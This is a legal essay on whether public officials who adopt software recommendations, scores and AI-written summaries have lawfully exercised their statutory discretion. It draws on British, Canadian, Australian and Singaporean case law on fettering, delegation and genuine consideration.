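# Rubber-Stamping of Algorithmic Recommendations by Public Officials

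## Officials, recommendations and the duty to decide

Rubber-stamping, in administrative law, means adopting a recommendation without forming one's own view of the case. The complaint is much older than computers, since ministers have always been able to sign whatever their advisers put in front of them. Now the recommendation often comes from software. Officials who deal with visas, benefits, bail or asylum open files that a program has already scored, sorted or summarised, or for which it has proposed an answer. If they simply adopt the program's output, the person legally appointed to make the decision may not be making it, even though it is issued in that person's name.

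### The power to choose, and who checks it

Legislators cannot foresee every case, so a statute will often provide that an officer "may" grant a licence, or must refuse one unless "satisfied" that the applicant is of good character. This kind of legal power to choose between outcomes is called a discretion, and it belongs to the official or body that the statute names. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) stated the basic rule that a person whom legislation requires to make a decision should not hand it to somebody else, because the designated person would then not be the one deciding. English law relaxes the rule for ministers, whose civil servants may act in their name (lawyers call this the Carltona doctrine, after a wartime case about the requisition of a factory). Sales warned against assuming the same latitude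 for an automated system.

People who think an official has broken these rules can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. A judge who would have granted the licence herself must let a refusal stand if the officer followed a fair procedure, stayed within the power, considered the right things and made a decision a reasonable officer could have made. The court also has limited evidence. As Sales described the English procedure, judges work mostly from written statements, seldom hear witnesses and do not ordinarily order the authority to hand over its documents. They rely instead on the authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully whatever bears on the case.

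A person who challenges a decision normally has to prove that it was flawed, and the decision stands until she does. Rubber-stamping is hard to prove because the claimant sees only the decision letter, while the flaw lies in what an official did or failed to do before sending it. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggests that where an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and send it back for a human official to take again. This would help a claimant who faces a score that the authority cannot explain, but it would do little for one whose official received an intelligible recommendation and never checked it.

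An official must also remain ready to depart from a rule, a policy or an output in a proper case. If she has bound herself in advance, she has fettered her discretion and acted unlawfully. The leading English authority is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*. The ministry paid investment grants but refused them for any item that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords ruled against the company, holding that a ministry may have even a firm rule if it is willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say. So an official who has followed a tool nine hundred times in a row has not fettered her discretion by that fact alone. The question is whether she was ready to depart from its recommendation in a case that called for it.

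### What the software hands over

Governments usually call such systems "automated decision-making". Schwarzmann (2024), a lawyer who represents migrants, compares British, Canadian and American immigration systems in *The Computer Says So*. She prefers the term "automated recommendation-making" because people take part at every stage. Her term fits the legal problem better. A recommendation tool is software that gives an official a score, label, summary, proposed outcome or draft but leaves the formal decision to the official, though how much the official decides in practice varies a good deal.

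A risk score is a number, or a band such as "moderate", for how likely something is to happen. Judges in Kentucky see one when they set bail, but they must still work out what the score omits, how much weight it deserves and what to order. The score comes with a recommended bond condition, which judges do sometimes override, meaning they decide to depart from it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) cites a study by Alex Albright, who found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation in favour of harsher terms for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An override is evidence that an official used her discretion, but it doesn't show that she used it well.

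The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, built a triage tool that gave some couples who planned to marry a red label, as possible sham marriages. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* recounts how lawyers at a charity, the Public Law Project, spent about two years on freedom-of-information requests to learn how the tool worked. They established that it was a random forest (a method that pools the votes of many decision trees) and that it relied on eight criteria. The Home Office revealed two of these, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements. The official still formally decides whether the marriage is genuine, but the label determines which couples come under suspicion. The Home Office's own equality assessment seemed to indicate that an investigation could begin without anyone reviewing the red referral by hand.

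The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to condense transcripts of asylum interviews. The caseworker still has to judge credibility, apply the law and decide. But the tool writes new text, and Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that new text can omit facts that bear on the decision. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that staff removed them. The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it drew these figures from the pilot evaluation, ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies. Caseworkers can still open the transcript,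 but a legal opinion summarised in March 2026 by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, found no safeguard that requires them to.

Some tools recommend a specific decision. GeoMatch, which Schwarzmann studied in the United States, predicts where a resettled refugee is most likely to find work and recommends a location, and the placement officer accepts it or picks another. Recommending that an official refuse a request is more sensitive. Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* reports that the AI strategy of Canada's immigration department allows tools to recommend options and to flag "straightforward, low-risk files" for a quick human decision, but not to refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

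Draft reasons come at the end of the decision process and may leave the official the least to do. The same department's officers use Chinook, an Excel-based program with a notes generator that offers stock sentences for refusals. The officer selects sentences, edits them and signs the result. Ordinarily a person writes reasons after thinking about a case, and writing them exposes gaps in the reasoning. When the sentences are already written, the officer has to make a deliberate effort to find those gaps. Jacqueline Bonisteel, an Ottawa immigration lawyer, told reporters that she now sees "canned lines" in almost every refusal. The department denies that technology explains the surge in court challenges.

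A summary can be dangerous even though it is further from the final answer than a proposed outcome or draft reasons. An official who receives a proposed outcome with the full file can check the proposal against the file. An official who reads only a neutral summary is free to choose the outcome, but software has selected the facts, and the official may never learn what it left out.

### Sixty files in a day

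Suppose a statute gives a caseworker the power to grant or refuse hardship payments and requires her to consider each applicant's circumstances. She has sixty files to decide in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each if she takes no breaks. For each file, a tool proposes granting or refusing the payment, and next to the proposal is a button marked "accept". By the end of the day she has accepted all sixty proposals, and the decision letters go out in her name.

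Whether an official who signs off on an algorithm's proposal has made a decision depends on how she reached it. Suppose that on Monday she reads each file and forms a view before looking at the proposal, then finds that she agrees with it. On Tuesday she looks at the proposal first and skims the file for anything that tells against it. On Wednesday she approves sixty proposals without reading the files and spends the afternoon on her email. The letters sent out are identical on all three days. I doubt that many lawyers would dispute that Monday's are decisions and Wednesday's are rubber stamps, but they would argue about Tuesday's.

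Eight minutes is ample for some files and hopeless for others, so the clock alone does not answer the question.

The answer matters because governments usually defend these tools by arguing that the software does not decide, and seldom by arguing that it decides well. When reporters asked about the Canadian system, the immigration minister's press secretary replied that "AI plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications" and that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review. If true, this is a good legal defence. Sales told the government lawyers that an authority should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions by machine at all, but that this question may not be significant where AI merely aids "an active human decision-taker". It becomes significant where the human takes no part in individual cases.

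Some statutes resolve the question in the authority's favour. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* gives the example of section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which permits the use of computers in making decisions. Under an Act like that, Wednesday's letters might be lawful. Under an Act that names the caseworker and does not mention computers, the arrangement is lawful only if she exercises her own judgment, and on Wednesday she did not. In that case, no authorised person took the sixty decisions. Even if the tool was right about all sixty applicants, that does not help the authority, because the court is not reviewing the merits. The problem is also likely to extend beyond one day's work. At sixty files a day, she signs about 13,000 letters in a working year of 220 days, and the same flaw in her method would affect a great many of them.

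Sales also suggested, in a lecture that does not bind any court, that use of a tool could be lawful where the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight beyond a token gesture, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. The caseworker has the authority, but whether she can consider all the relevant data in eight minutes depends on the file. Because Sales said "can show", the official would have to give some explanation even though the burden of proof formally lies on the other side.

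### Whether a court has reached the question

Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023 about automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. They thought existing principles of judicial review, including the rule against fettering, could deal with this bias, but observed that these principles were "not yet applied by the courts in practice" to it.

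They expected proof to be the difficulty, and distinguished two kinds of case. Sometimes deference to software produces an obvious error, such as a refusal that ignores an important fact. The claimant can challenge that error directly, and the court need not ask why the official made it. In other cases the claimant is complaining about the deference itself. Their example is a triage system in which every file flagged as high-risk ends in an adverse decision. A court would then have to examine whether officials had come to depend on the flag, probably using data on patterns of decisions, which the government may not have collected or published.

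More than three years later, the observation still appears to hold in Britain. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a set of slides by two barristers for a talk that June, lists "Unlawful delegation?" and "Fettering of discretion?" as challenges for judicial review but cites no case under either. The cases on fettering that Sales cited in his lecture concern human advisers and written policies. Canadian lawyers are in a similar position, although their Federal Court has heard complaints about Chinook. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, from September 2026, describes whether decision-makers, rather than their tools, are considering the substance of a case as a pressing concern, and treats the case law as still evolving.

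Recent judgments have come close to ruling on officials' deference to software, but have not done so. On 14 July 2026 Britain's Upper Tribunal dealt with the case of a woman whose asylum claim the Home Office had refused on the basis of a country policy note (CPIN). Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* reports the judge's finding that apparently "no such CPIN has ever existed". A judge in the lower tribunal had also relied on the note, which neither that judge nor the Home Office official can have read. In November, Mach's *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (2026) reported a similar Canadian case, in which a Federal Court judge said that a non-existent citation undermined the decision. Both cases belong to the easier of Kazim and Tomlinson's categories, because a non-existent source is a flaw whether a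 machine or a person invented it, and a court can identify that flaw without asking how much anyone deferred to software.

A claimant could cite an American case from May 2026 for the proposition that the right person must decide, but the case leaves open what happens when that person defers to software of her own accord. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, had cancelled some 1,400 grants after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used ChatGPT to help choose them. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) describes a 143-page opinion in which Judge Colleen McMahon sharply criticised that use. CBS News reports that the grounds were the First Amendment, equal protection and DOGE's lack of statutory authority. The agency's acting chair had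 the formal role but did not make the decision. According to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, he told DOGE that many of the rationales "mischaracterized" the grants, and then wrote that "as you’ve made clear, it’s your decision". He had noticed the errors but gave way to pressure from other people, which is nearly the reverse of trusting a machine too much.

The gap exists partly because disputes end early or never start. Campaigners sued over the Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, which gave visa applications risk ratings, but in 2020 the ministry said it would abandon the tool, so no court ruled on how far its officers had deferred to the ratings. Most applicants never sue. The Home Office had never told any of Schwarzmann's clients that such a tool had played a part, and Open Rights Group found in October 2026 that asylum claimants are still not told when AI has summarised their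 case.

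## Which legal wrong rubber-stamping is

A claimant who challenges rubber-stamping has to tell the court which recognised rule the official broke, because rubber-stamping is not itself a ground of judicial review. At least five could apply: the rules against fettering discretion, acting under dictation and unauthorised delegation, and the duties to consider relevant matters and to inquire. These overlap, and lawyers often plead several together, but each requires different proof, so a claimant can lose on one and win on another with the same facts.

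### The five candidates

A claimant who alleges fettering, for which British Oxygen is the leading case, must show that the official would not have departed from her rule whatever the applicant told her. A written rule may prove this, and so may a practice that officials no longer depart from, even though they are formally free to. Lawyers call the second kind de facto fettering. Most complaints about recommendation tools would probably be of that kind, since few departments will put in writing that officers must follow the software's recommendations.

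An official acts under dictation when the law requires her to decide for herself but she decides as someone else directs. In the best-known case, Roncarelli v Duplessis (1959), the premier of Quebec directed the manager of the province's liquor commission to cancel a restaurateur's licence, and the Supreme Court of Canada held the premier liable in damages. The claimant needs evidence both that someone gave a direction and that the official acted on it. In a case about cruise ships, the Port of Singapore Authority had a condition that it would refuse a berth to any vessel if the police gambling branch and the tourist board decided that it should. The judge, Prakash (2007), recalled in *Komoco Motors Pte Ltd v Registrar of Vehicles and another* that she had struck down the condition because the Authority could not take orders from other agencies. But the Authority's refusal of a particular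 ship stood because, as Chan (2008) explained in *Registrar of Vehicles v Komoco Motors Pte Ltd*, it had made its own decision about that ship and had not simply relied on the condition.

Delegation goes further than dictation because the official does not decide at all, but leaves the decision to someone the statute does not empower to make it. In Barnard v National Dock Labour Board (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a labour board could not leave the suspension of dockers to its port manager. The claimant must show that someone else actually made the decision and that the statute did not permit this, expressly or by implication. The Carltona doctrine defeats many such claims against ministers.

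To establish that an official failed to consider relevant matters, a claimant must identify something the statute required the official to consider and show that she left it out. The standard authority is the Wednesbury case (1948), better known for its test of unreasonableness. Showing that the official gave the matter little weight is not enough, since English courts leave weight to the decision-maker. (Australian courts also examine the quality of the consideration, which has to be "proper, genuine and realistic".) An algorithmic tool complicates this test because its output is itself something the official considers. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that an output's relevance may depend on its quality, and that a tool can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. For example, a fraud detector may find most fraudsters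 but also wrongly flag many honest people.

The duty to inquire comes from the Tameside case (1977), in which the House of Lords asked whether an education secretary had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed. A claimant must show that the official went without information that any reasonable official would have sought. This ground suits complaints about summaries, because a caseworker who studies a software summary carefully but never opens the interview transcript may have breached the duty even if she considered everything in front of her.

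Kazim and Tomlinson classify excessive reliance on software under three of the five wrongs: fettering, failure to consider relevant matters and breach of the duty to inquire. They add that an official who uses an output for a decision it was not designed to support may be taking an irrelevant matter into account or making an error of fact. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, omits dictation and delegation, but the case they cite for fettering could support either of those.

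### The minister who let another minister decide

In Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from farmland in Surrey. The land lay in a "Waters reservation", an area that government policy protected for agriculture. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing, who had the statutory power to decide. The Minister of Agriculture objected to the digging both before and during the public inquiry.

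The Minister of Housing explained in his decision letter that his policy was not to allow mineral working in these reservations if the Minister of Agriculture opposed it. He dismissed the appeal because the Minister of Agriculture was opposed.

In the passage that Prakash quotes, Mr Justice Willis accepted that courts may interfere with policy decisions only within narrow limits. The government's barrister offered a charitable reading of the letter, in which the minister had weighed everything and had not found the case exceptional enough to relax his policy. Willis thought that a letter to that effect might have been lawful, but he could not read this one that way. Both sides agreed that the minister had to be open to persuasion, and Willis asked how an applicant could ever establish an exceptional case when the answer depended on another minister's inflexible attitude. He quashed the decision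 because the Minister of Housing had fettered his discretion so completely that the Minister of Agriculture had, in effect, decided the appeal.

The Minister of Housing gave the decision away through his own policy, without being ordered to, so lawyers can cite the case for fettering, dictation or delegation.

### Software in the other minister's place

In Lavender, the Minister of Housing went wrong by treating the Minister of Agriculture's position as conclusive, even though the Minister of Agriculture had issued no orders. The same reasoning could apply to reliance on a program, which issues no orders and has no authority over anyone. Suppose an immigration office adopts a policy of refusing every application that its tool marks red. An officer who follows the policy is in the same position as the Minister of Housing. The applicant is arguably worse off than the gravel company, because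 the Minister of Agriculture could at least have changed his mind after hearing the evidence. A score changes only when the data or the model changes, so an applicant cannot affect it with a point that has no field on the form.

Even if the tool did take the decision, the officer may not have delegated her discretion to it. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm is not a site of discretion. He sees a danger in how automation changes relationships between the people involved, so that nobody exercises the discretion that the legislature and the public expect. On that view, a program cannot receive a delegated power, so a lawyer should look instead for the people who shaped its recommendations, such as the analyst who set the threshold for a red label, and for the managers who told staff to rely on those recommendations.

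*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for public bodies, classifies the wrong by who made the software. Officials who defer too much to an in-house algorithm fetter their discretion, while those who defer too much to an outside product improperly delegate it to the developer. The distinction has some basis, since a department's own algorithm resembles a departmental policy. A private supplier has no role under the statute, and a lawyer would struggle to argue that a software company was the minister's alter ego under Carltona. But a caseworker who signs proposals unread does the same thing whoever made the software. Some tools are also hard to classify as in-house or external, such as the Home Office's asylum summariser, which runs on an OpenAI model. And delegation requires that someone else took the decision, which is hard to say of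 a company that sold a scoring model three years ago and has never heard of the applicant. A claimant who pleads fettering avoids that difficulty, because she has to prove only that the official's mind was closed.

A later case about a very simple scoring system shows the limits of Lavender. The Audit Commission, which graded English councils, had a rule that a council with less than one star for social services could not rate above "weak" overall. A separate inspectorate awarded the stars, and a few lines of code could have applied the rule. The London borough of Ealing had scored enough points to be "good", but the commission demoted it by two grades under the rule, as Cirell and Bennett (2005) recount in *Curtain falls on Ealing review*. Ealing won in the High Court, where the judge called the downgrade "an automatic consequence of someone else’s decision", according to Kenny in *Audit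 Commission’s judgement was wrong, High Court rules*.

The Court of Appeal reversed him within months in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council*. According to the journalist Amy Taylor, Lord Justice Keene held that the commission had lawfully decided to "adopt certain principles". The court found no unlawful delegation, and noted that the inspectorate was a statutory body with a duty to assess social services. So an authority may sometimes give another body's verdict automatic effect. A department could try to extend that reasoning to software, but a commercial model has no statutory duty to assess anyone. The commission was also grading councils under published principles, not deciding whether one person's circumstances justified an exception.

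### The argument from routine adoption

The case for calling routine adoption unlawful has four steps.

1. The statute gives the choice to this official.
2. She must be ready to depart from the tool's output in a proper case.
3. She routinely adopts the output, which shows that she is not ready.
4. So she has fettered her discretion.

Whether a statute gives the official a choice depends on its wording, which usually predates the tool. The Singapore litigation in Komoco depended partly on such wording. Under the road traffic rules, the Registrar of Vehicles had to "determine" the value of each imported car, after making such enquiries as she thought fit, in order to set a registration fee. Since 1968 registrars had adopted the value that Customs used for import duty. When Customs raised its values after an audit, the Registrar charged the importer Komoco about S$7 million more on 17,448 cars.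 Komoco objected that she had determined nothing. She replied that the rule merely gave her the final say on the figure. Prakash rejected this. To determine something can mean to settle it by investigation or to fix it authoritatively, and because the rule provided for enquiries followed by a decision, Prakash read it as requiring judgment. A court would have to examine the wording of any statute under which an official now receives a score in the same way. The argument that the official must exercise judgment does not apply where the statute authorises a computer to decide.

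The requirement of readiness comes from British Oxygen, but courts vary in how strictly they apply it. Williams describes a spectrum from cases in which judges allowed a policy only a small part in the decision to cases in which they tolerated fairly automatic application, such as the immigration case EK (Ivory Coast) (2014). In the cases she collects on scoring tools, courts have tended to preserve officials' discretion. In State v Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a reoffending risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and that the sentencing judge must explain what else independently supports the sentence. English courts have accepted the systems councils use to allocate disability support, partly because those systems were only a starting point.

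Williams has a good reply to any department that claims its tool, unlike the ministry's £25 threshold in British Oxygen, is already individual because it calculates each recommendation from the applicant's own data. She draws a contrast with medicine, where doctors test each patient for a particular mutation before offering the cancer drug vemurafenib, because it works only in patients whose tumours carry that mutation. A risk score puts a person into a group with a certain record, but usually nobody tests whether she is like the rest of the group, and often nobody could. The official's readiness to depart from the recommendation has to make up for that missing test.

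The weak step is inferring a closed mind from routine adoption, because an official may agree with a tool because it is good. Suppose the tool is wrong in one case out of fifty, at random, and a flawless official overrides it every time it is wrong. She has about a 30% chance of overriding nothing in a day of sixty files. Over nine hundred files, that chance falls to roughly one in 80 million, and a claimant could fairly say that an official with no overrides had stopped checking. But if the tool is wrong only once in a thousand cases, the flawless official has about a 41% chance of agreeing with it in all nine hundred. An unbroken run of agreement therefore proves very little until the court knows how often the tool is wrong, which the claimant will seldom be able to show.

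In Komoco, forty years of agreement with Customs' valuations did not make the Registrar's decision unlawful. Prakash had ruled for the importer. The Registrar had met Komoco and its consultants for two hours and returned two months later with the same figure, and the minutes recorded no answer to their arguments except that the policy was clear. Prakash inferred that the Registrar had not genuinely considered them. On appeal, Chief Justice Chan disagreed. The Registrar had taken no instructions from Customs. She had chosen to use its figures, under her own power, because Customs had better information and an importer could contest a valuation before Customs and then in the High Court. She had also sworn that she considered whether Komoco's material justified departing from those figures, and the court believed her. In the court's view, she could treat the result of a two-year audit as correct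 until someone showed that it was not.

This judgment should be very useful to a government lawyer defending a recommendation tool, because it suggests that an official can use her discretion once, when she picks a reliable source, and then follow that source for decades. But the Registrar had only arithmetic left to do after adopting a value. Chan contrasted this with the port's decision on a berth, which required weighing various factors each time. Deciding whether a marriage is genuine, or whether hardship deserves a payment, is much more like deciding on a berth than calculating a fee. The importer also had a right to appeal against the source, while a couple with a red label may not know that the label exists.

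So a claimant who can show routine adoption also needs evidence of what the official would have done if the tool had been wrong. In Lavender, the minister's own letter provided that evidence. A manager's instruction to follow the tool would also be enough, as would a plainly mistaken recommendation that the official signed when the file contained contrary evidence. With such evidence the conclusion follows, and the record of agreement helps show that the case was not an isolated lapse.

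### Four officials

Four colleagues of the caseworker who has sixty files a day use the same tool to decide hardship payments. The Act they work under gives the decision to each of them personally.

Official A reads every file and always agrees with the tool. She has done nothing wrong, as long as she would have departed from a recommendation she thought mistaken. She need not disagree now and then to prove her independence, and doing so would mean treating some applicants badly for the sake of appearances. Her practical difficulty is that she looks the same in a table of outcomes as a colleague who accepts every recommendation without reading the file.

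Official B is that colleague. She signs files without reading them, and every outcome happens to be correct. Fettering is the obvious charge but may not be the best one, because B might sincerely say that she would override a bad recommendation if she noticed one, even though she never looks for one. Failure to consider relevant matters is easier to establish, because the statute required her to consider each applicant's circumstances and she did not know what they were. She also breached the duty to inquire by not opening the files she had. If her employer set up the work on the assumption that nobody would read the files, a claimant could add unauthorised delegation, but would have to identify who received the power. The correct outcomes do not excuse these breaches, though they may affect whether a court orders anything. B would have a much better defence under a rule like the Singapore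 one, where the official chooses her own enquiries and the tool supplies only a quantity.

Official C reads each file closely and forms a view, but believes that she must follow the tool, so she does. She is more diligent than B but has just as clearly failed to use her discretion. If she believes this because a manager told her so, she has acted under the manager's dictation. If she reached the belief herself, she has misunderstood her power, which Prakash gives as another way an official can wrongly fail to exercise a discretion. Fettering fits either case. C's best defence would be the one that succeeded for the port in the cruise-ship case. If her notes show that she independently reached the same answer as the tool and decided on that basis, the decision may stand despite her mistaken belief, but it should fall if they show that she disagreed and signed anyway.

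Official D may depart from the tool, but only if she writes reasons and a supervisor approves. The duty to write reasons is unobjectionable in itself, because an authority may have a policy and ask its staff to justify exceptions. The need for approval is harder to defend, because the statute gives the choice to D. When she agrees with the tool, she decides for herself and there is no wrong. But when she wants to grant a payment that the tool would refuse and the supervisor says no, she signs a refusal she disagrees with on the supervisor's orders, which is dictation. It would not be dictation if the statute gave the power to the department, or to a minister for whom both of them could act, because the supervisor would then be entitled to decide.

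D may also want to depart from the recommendation but never ask for approval, because asking takes an hour and her supervisor usually refuses. This is de facto fettering, but establishing it may depend on her admitting it. She is formally free to depart, and the authority can show the court a written approval procedure. A claimant would have to prove that the burden of asking had closed D's mind in practice, and would need to know how such rules affect the officials who work under them.

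## What genuine consideration requires of the official

The Australian standard of "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" (genuine consideration for short) requires an official to apply her mind to the case, whereas fettering concerns whether her mind was closed. A claimant who relies on this standard can succeed against an official who was willing to override the software but never looked for a reason to.

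### Khan, Tickner and Carrascalao

The phrase "genuine consideration" comes from Khan v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs (1987), where the complaint was that an official had applied a policy without regard to the individual case. Justice Gummow held that the minister's delegate had to consider the merits genuinely and be willing to set the policy aside if the applicant's situation called for it. An official can do the first without the second, as Official C did when she read every file closely but thought the tool bound her.

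Tickner v Chapman (1995) explained what considering something involves, which Khan did not. The statute in Tickner let a minister protect areas important to Aboriginal people once he had considered a report and the public representations attached to it. Chief Justice Black said that considering a document involves "an active intellectual process" directed at it. Justice Burchett said that the minister had to understand the facts in the documents and the arguments based on them. Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their assessment of the material's value. Justice Kiefel added that he had to know who was making each representation.

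That statute expressly required the minister to consider the representations, which many statutes do not. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia applied the same test to a power with no such express requirement. The minister had cancelled two men's visas in one evening, with some 700 pages in front of him. He accepted that he had to consider the merits, and the court held that this also required an active intellectual process. Care mattered more because the men had no right to be heard before he decided.

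A court looks at all the circumstances to judge whether an official gave genuine consideration, including the nature and volume of the material and the purpose of the statute. The court said it would not lightly find against an official and would need clear evidence to do so. An official does not have to mention every document and argument in her reasons.

### Relying on a summary

In Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), the High Court of Australia accepted that ministers do not read whole files. A commissioner had recommended a grant of land to Aboriginal people. A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct the commissioner's findings about the harm to its interests, but the department's brief to a new minister left out these corrections. The minister lost the case. Justice Brennan said that a minister may rely on his department to analyse and condense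 the material without handing over the decision. But if the department leaves out a fact the minister is bound to consider, Brennan said, "his ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision".

In Tickner, Kiefel seemed to take a stricter view. She wrote that a "mere summary" was not enough, because the minister would then be considering "someone else's view" of the representations. But she also said that he need not read each one personally, as long as his staff gave him a full account of their contents. Black thought that some representations could be summarised effectively and that others needed to be read personally. He gave a representation containing photographs as an example of one whose form might matter.

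The court in Carrascalao allowed summaries but said that a materially deficient one may suggest that the minister did not decide properly. It considered summarising an argument riskier than summarising a fact, because the argument may lose its force. It also said that if the summary advises the minister to look at a particular document himself, he has to take that advice into account.

Two later High Court cases settled many of the remaining questions. In both, the government had to cancel a person's visa because the person was in prison, and the person then asked it to revoke the cancellation for "another reason".

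In the High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), a man from South Sudan had written that he would face torture and death if Australia returned him. The minister's delegate noted the claim but left it to be assessed in a separate application for a protection visa. The majority held that the delegate had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written, and had done so. The effort required depends on the length, clarity and relevance of the material, and the decision-maker decides how much weight to give it. The delegate could lawfully leave the claim for later, so an official can genuinely consider a point without resolving it. Justice Edelman dissented, and *Justice deferred* (Honnery, 2022) points out that he titled his judgment "A sentence of death".

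The High Court of Australia decided in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) that the word "read" did not rule out a minister who looked only at a summary. Joseph McQueen, an American with drug convictions, had sent in documents including letters from himself, his partner and his children. The minister received a 13-page submission summarising them, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing, and 213 pages containing the originals and other material. He read the submission and the draft reasons but none of the originals.

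Boughey (2024) recounts in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* that the minister circled his choices, signed beside the "sign here" stickers and wrote no comments. His office then sent the department a photograph of the signed page on someone's lap in a car. McQueen argued that the minister had in effect delegated the decision to the officials who drafted the reasons. The trial judge, Justice Colvin, rejected that argument and the charge of rubber-stamping, but found that the minister had not genuinely considered representations he had never read. Three appeal judges agreed with Colvin and thought that a reader might well get a different impression from seeing McQueen's plea in his own handwriting.

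All seven High Court judges disagreed with the courts below. Five of them said in a joint judgment that a minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and gives a full account of the essential content. They treated handwriting and colourful language as elaboration. The other two, Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, said that a claimant must identify something in the originals so important that a minister who missed it had not considered the representations at all. McQueen had not claimed that the summary contained a mistake or left out any representation. In his signed reasons, the minister said he had considered McQueen's documents. The High Court accepted that this was inaccurate but let the decision stand.

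A minister can read 28 pages that other people wrote, sign their draft and still make a lawful decision, as long as the draft gives his actual reasons. A claimant cannot show that a decision was unlawful by proving alone that the official never opened the file.

### When software writes the summary

The joint judgment in McQueen relies on a view of government departments that it quotes from Lord Diplock, an English judge, who said that the law treats the collective knowledge of a minister's civil servants as the minister's own. The department's mistakes become the minister's as well. Boughey argues that the rule assumes expert and independent public servants, and she cites inquiries which found that some had become too eager to please. One was the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. It found that officials' failure to give frank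 advice had contributed to the scheme.

None of these cases involved a summary written by software, and the analogy is imperfect. When a public servant leaves something out of a brief, she has normally decided that it did not matter, and the minister can ask her why. A language model may leave out a fact without anyone having decided that it did not matter. A court could still treat the output as the department's work, since the department chose the tool, and the official would then be responsible for its omissions.

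It is also uncertain how far the rule protects officials below the minister. Brennan justified summaries partly by "the press of ministerial business", a reason that does not apply to a caseworker whose job is to read files. But the joint judgment in McQueen also relied on the fact that the statute did not specify how the decision-maker should learn what the representations contained, and that reasoning would cover a caseworker too.

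If the Australian rules apply to software, the result depends on what the tool gives the official. Suppose a woman asks for a hardship payment because her electricity supplier is about to disconnect her, and her letter says that her son depends on a ventilator.

The tool's summary might mention the unpaid bill but leave out the ventilator. An official who studies that summary carefully and refuses the payment has still failed to consider a material fact, and under Peko-Wallsend it is no defence that she didn't know about it. The applicant can point to what is missing, which McQueen could not do. The applicant's case is weaker if the summary says "medical needs in household", because the official has then received a version of the fact. Jagot and Beech-Jones would not find an error merely because the wording or emotional impact differed, so the applicant would have to show that the ventilator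 was part of the essential content. I think she would succeed, since "medical needs" could mean something as minor as hay fever. The Home Office's asylum pilot also showed that courts have reason not to assume software summaries are accurate.

A score raises a simpler problem. An official who sees only "hardship: 31 out of 100" doesn't know what the woman said, so she cannot understand or evaluate it. The score is the kind of assessment of worth that Burchett said a minister could not simply rely on. Even a perfectly accurate score would not help her, because it contains no facts for her to consider. She can avoid the problem by also reading the file, but Khan would then require her to be ready to disagree with the score.

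The closest equivalent to the minister's folder in McQueen is a tool that proposes an outcome, sets out the facts and arguments, and attaches the sources. If that account is accurate and complete, and the official reads it and adopts its reasoning as her own, she can probably accept the proposal without opening the sources. An official who accepts the proposal unread can't rely on McQueen, because the minister in that case read his 28 pages.

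According to the joint judgment, a minister whose department asks him to engage directly with a document must at least think about whether to do so. If an on-screen warning tells the official to check the sources before deciding on each proposal, she may have to think about whether to check them in every case. A department that added the warning to protect itself might therefore have given claimants another argument. Jagot and Beech-Jones were less strict, and said that failing to consider whether to engage with the document does not by itself invalidate a decision.

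### Whether the test lets judges decide the merits

Government lawyers have long objected that requiring genuine consideration lets judges overturn decisions they merely dislike. A judge who thinks a refusal harsh may reason that nobody who had really considered the case could have refused, and conclude that the official did not consider it. The claimant then wins on the merits, although the court says it is reviewing only the process. Software makes this reasoning more tempting, because a judge who thinks a tool's recommendation was wrong can easily infer that the official who accepted it did not really consider the case.

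In Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZJSS (2010), the High Court referred with apparent approval to Justice Basten's warning, in the New South Wales case Swift v SAS Trustee Corporation, that the phrase could lead courts into reviewing the merits. The majority in Plaintiff M1 repeated the warning, saying that such labels can become "a kind of general warrant" to scrutinise any decision.

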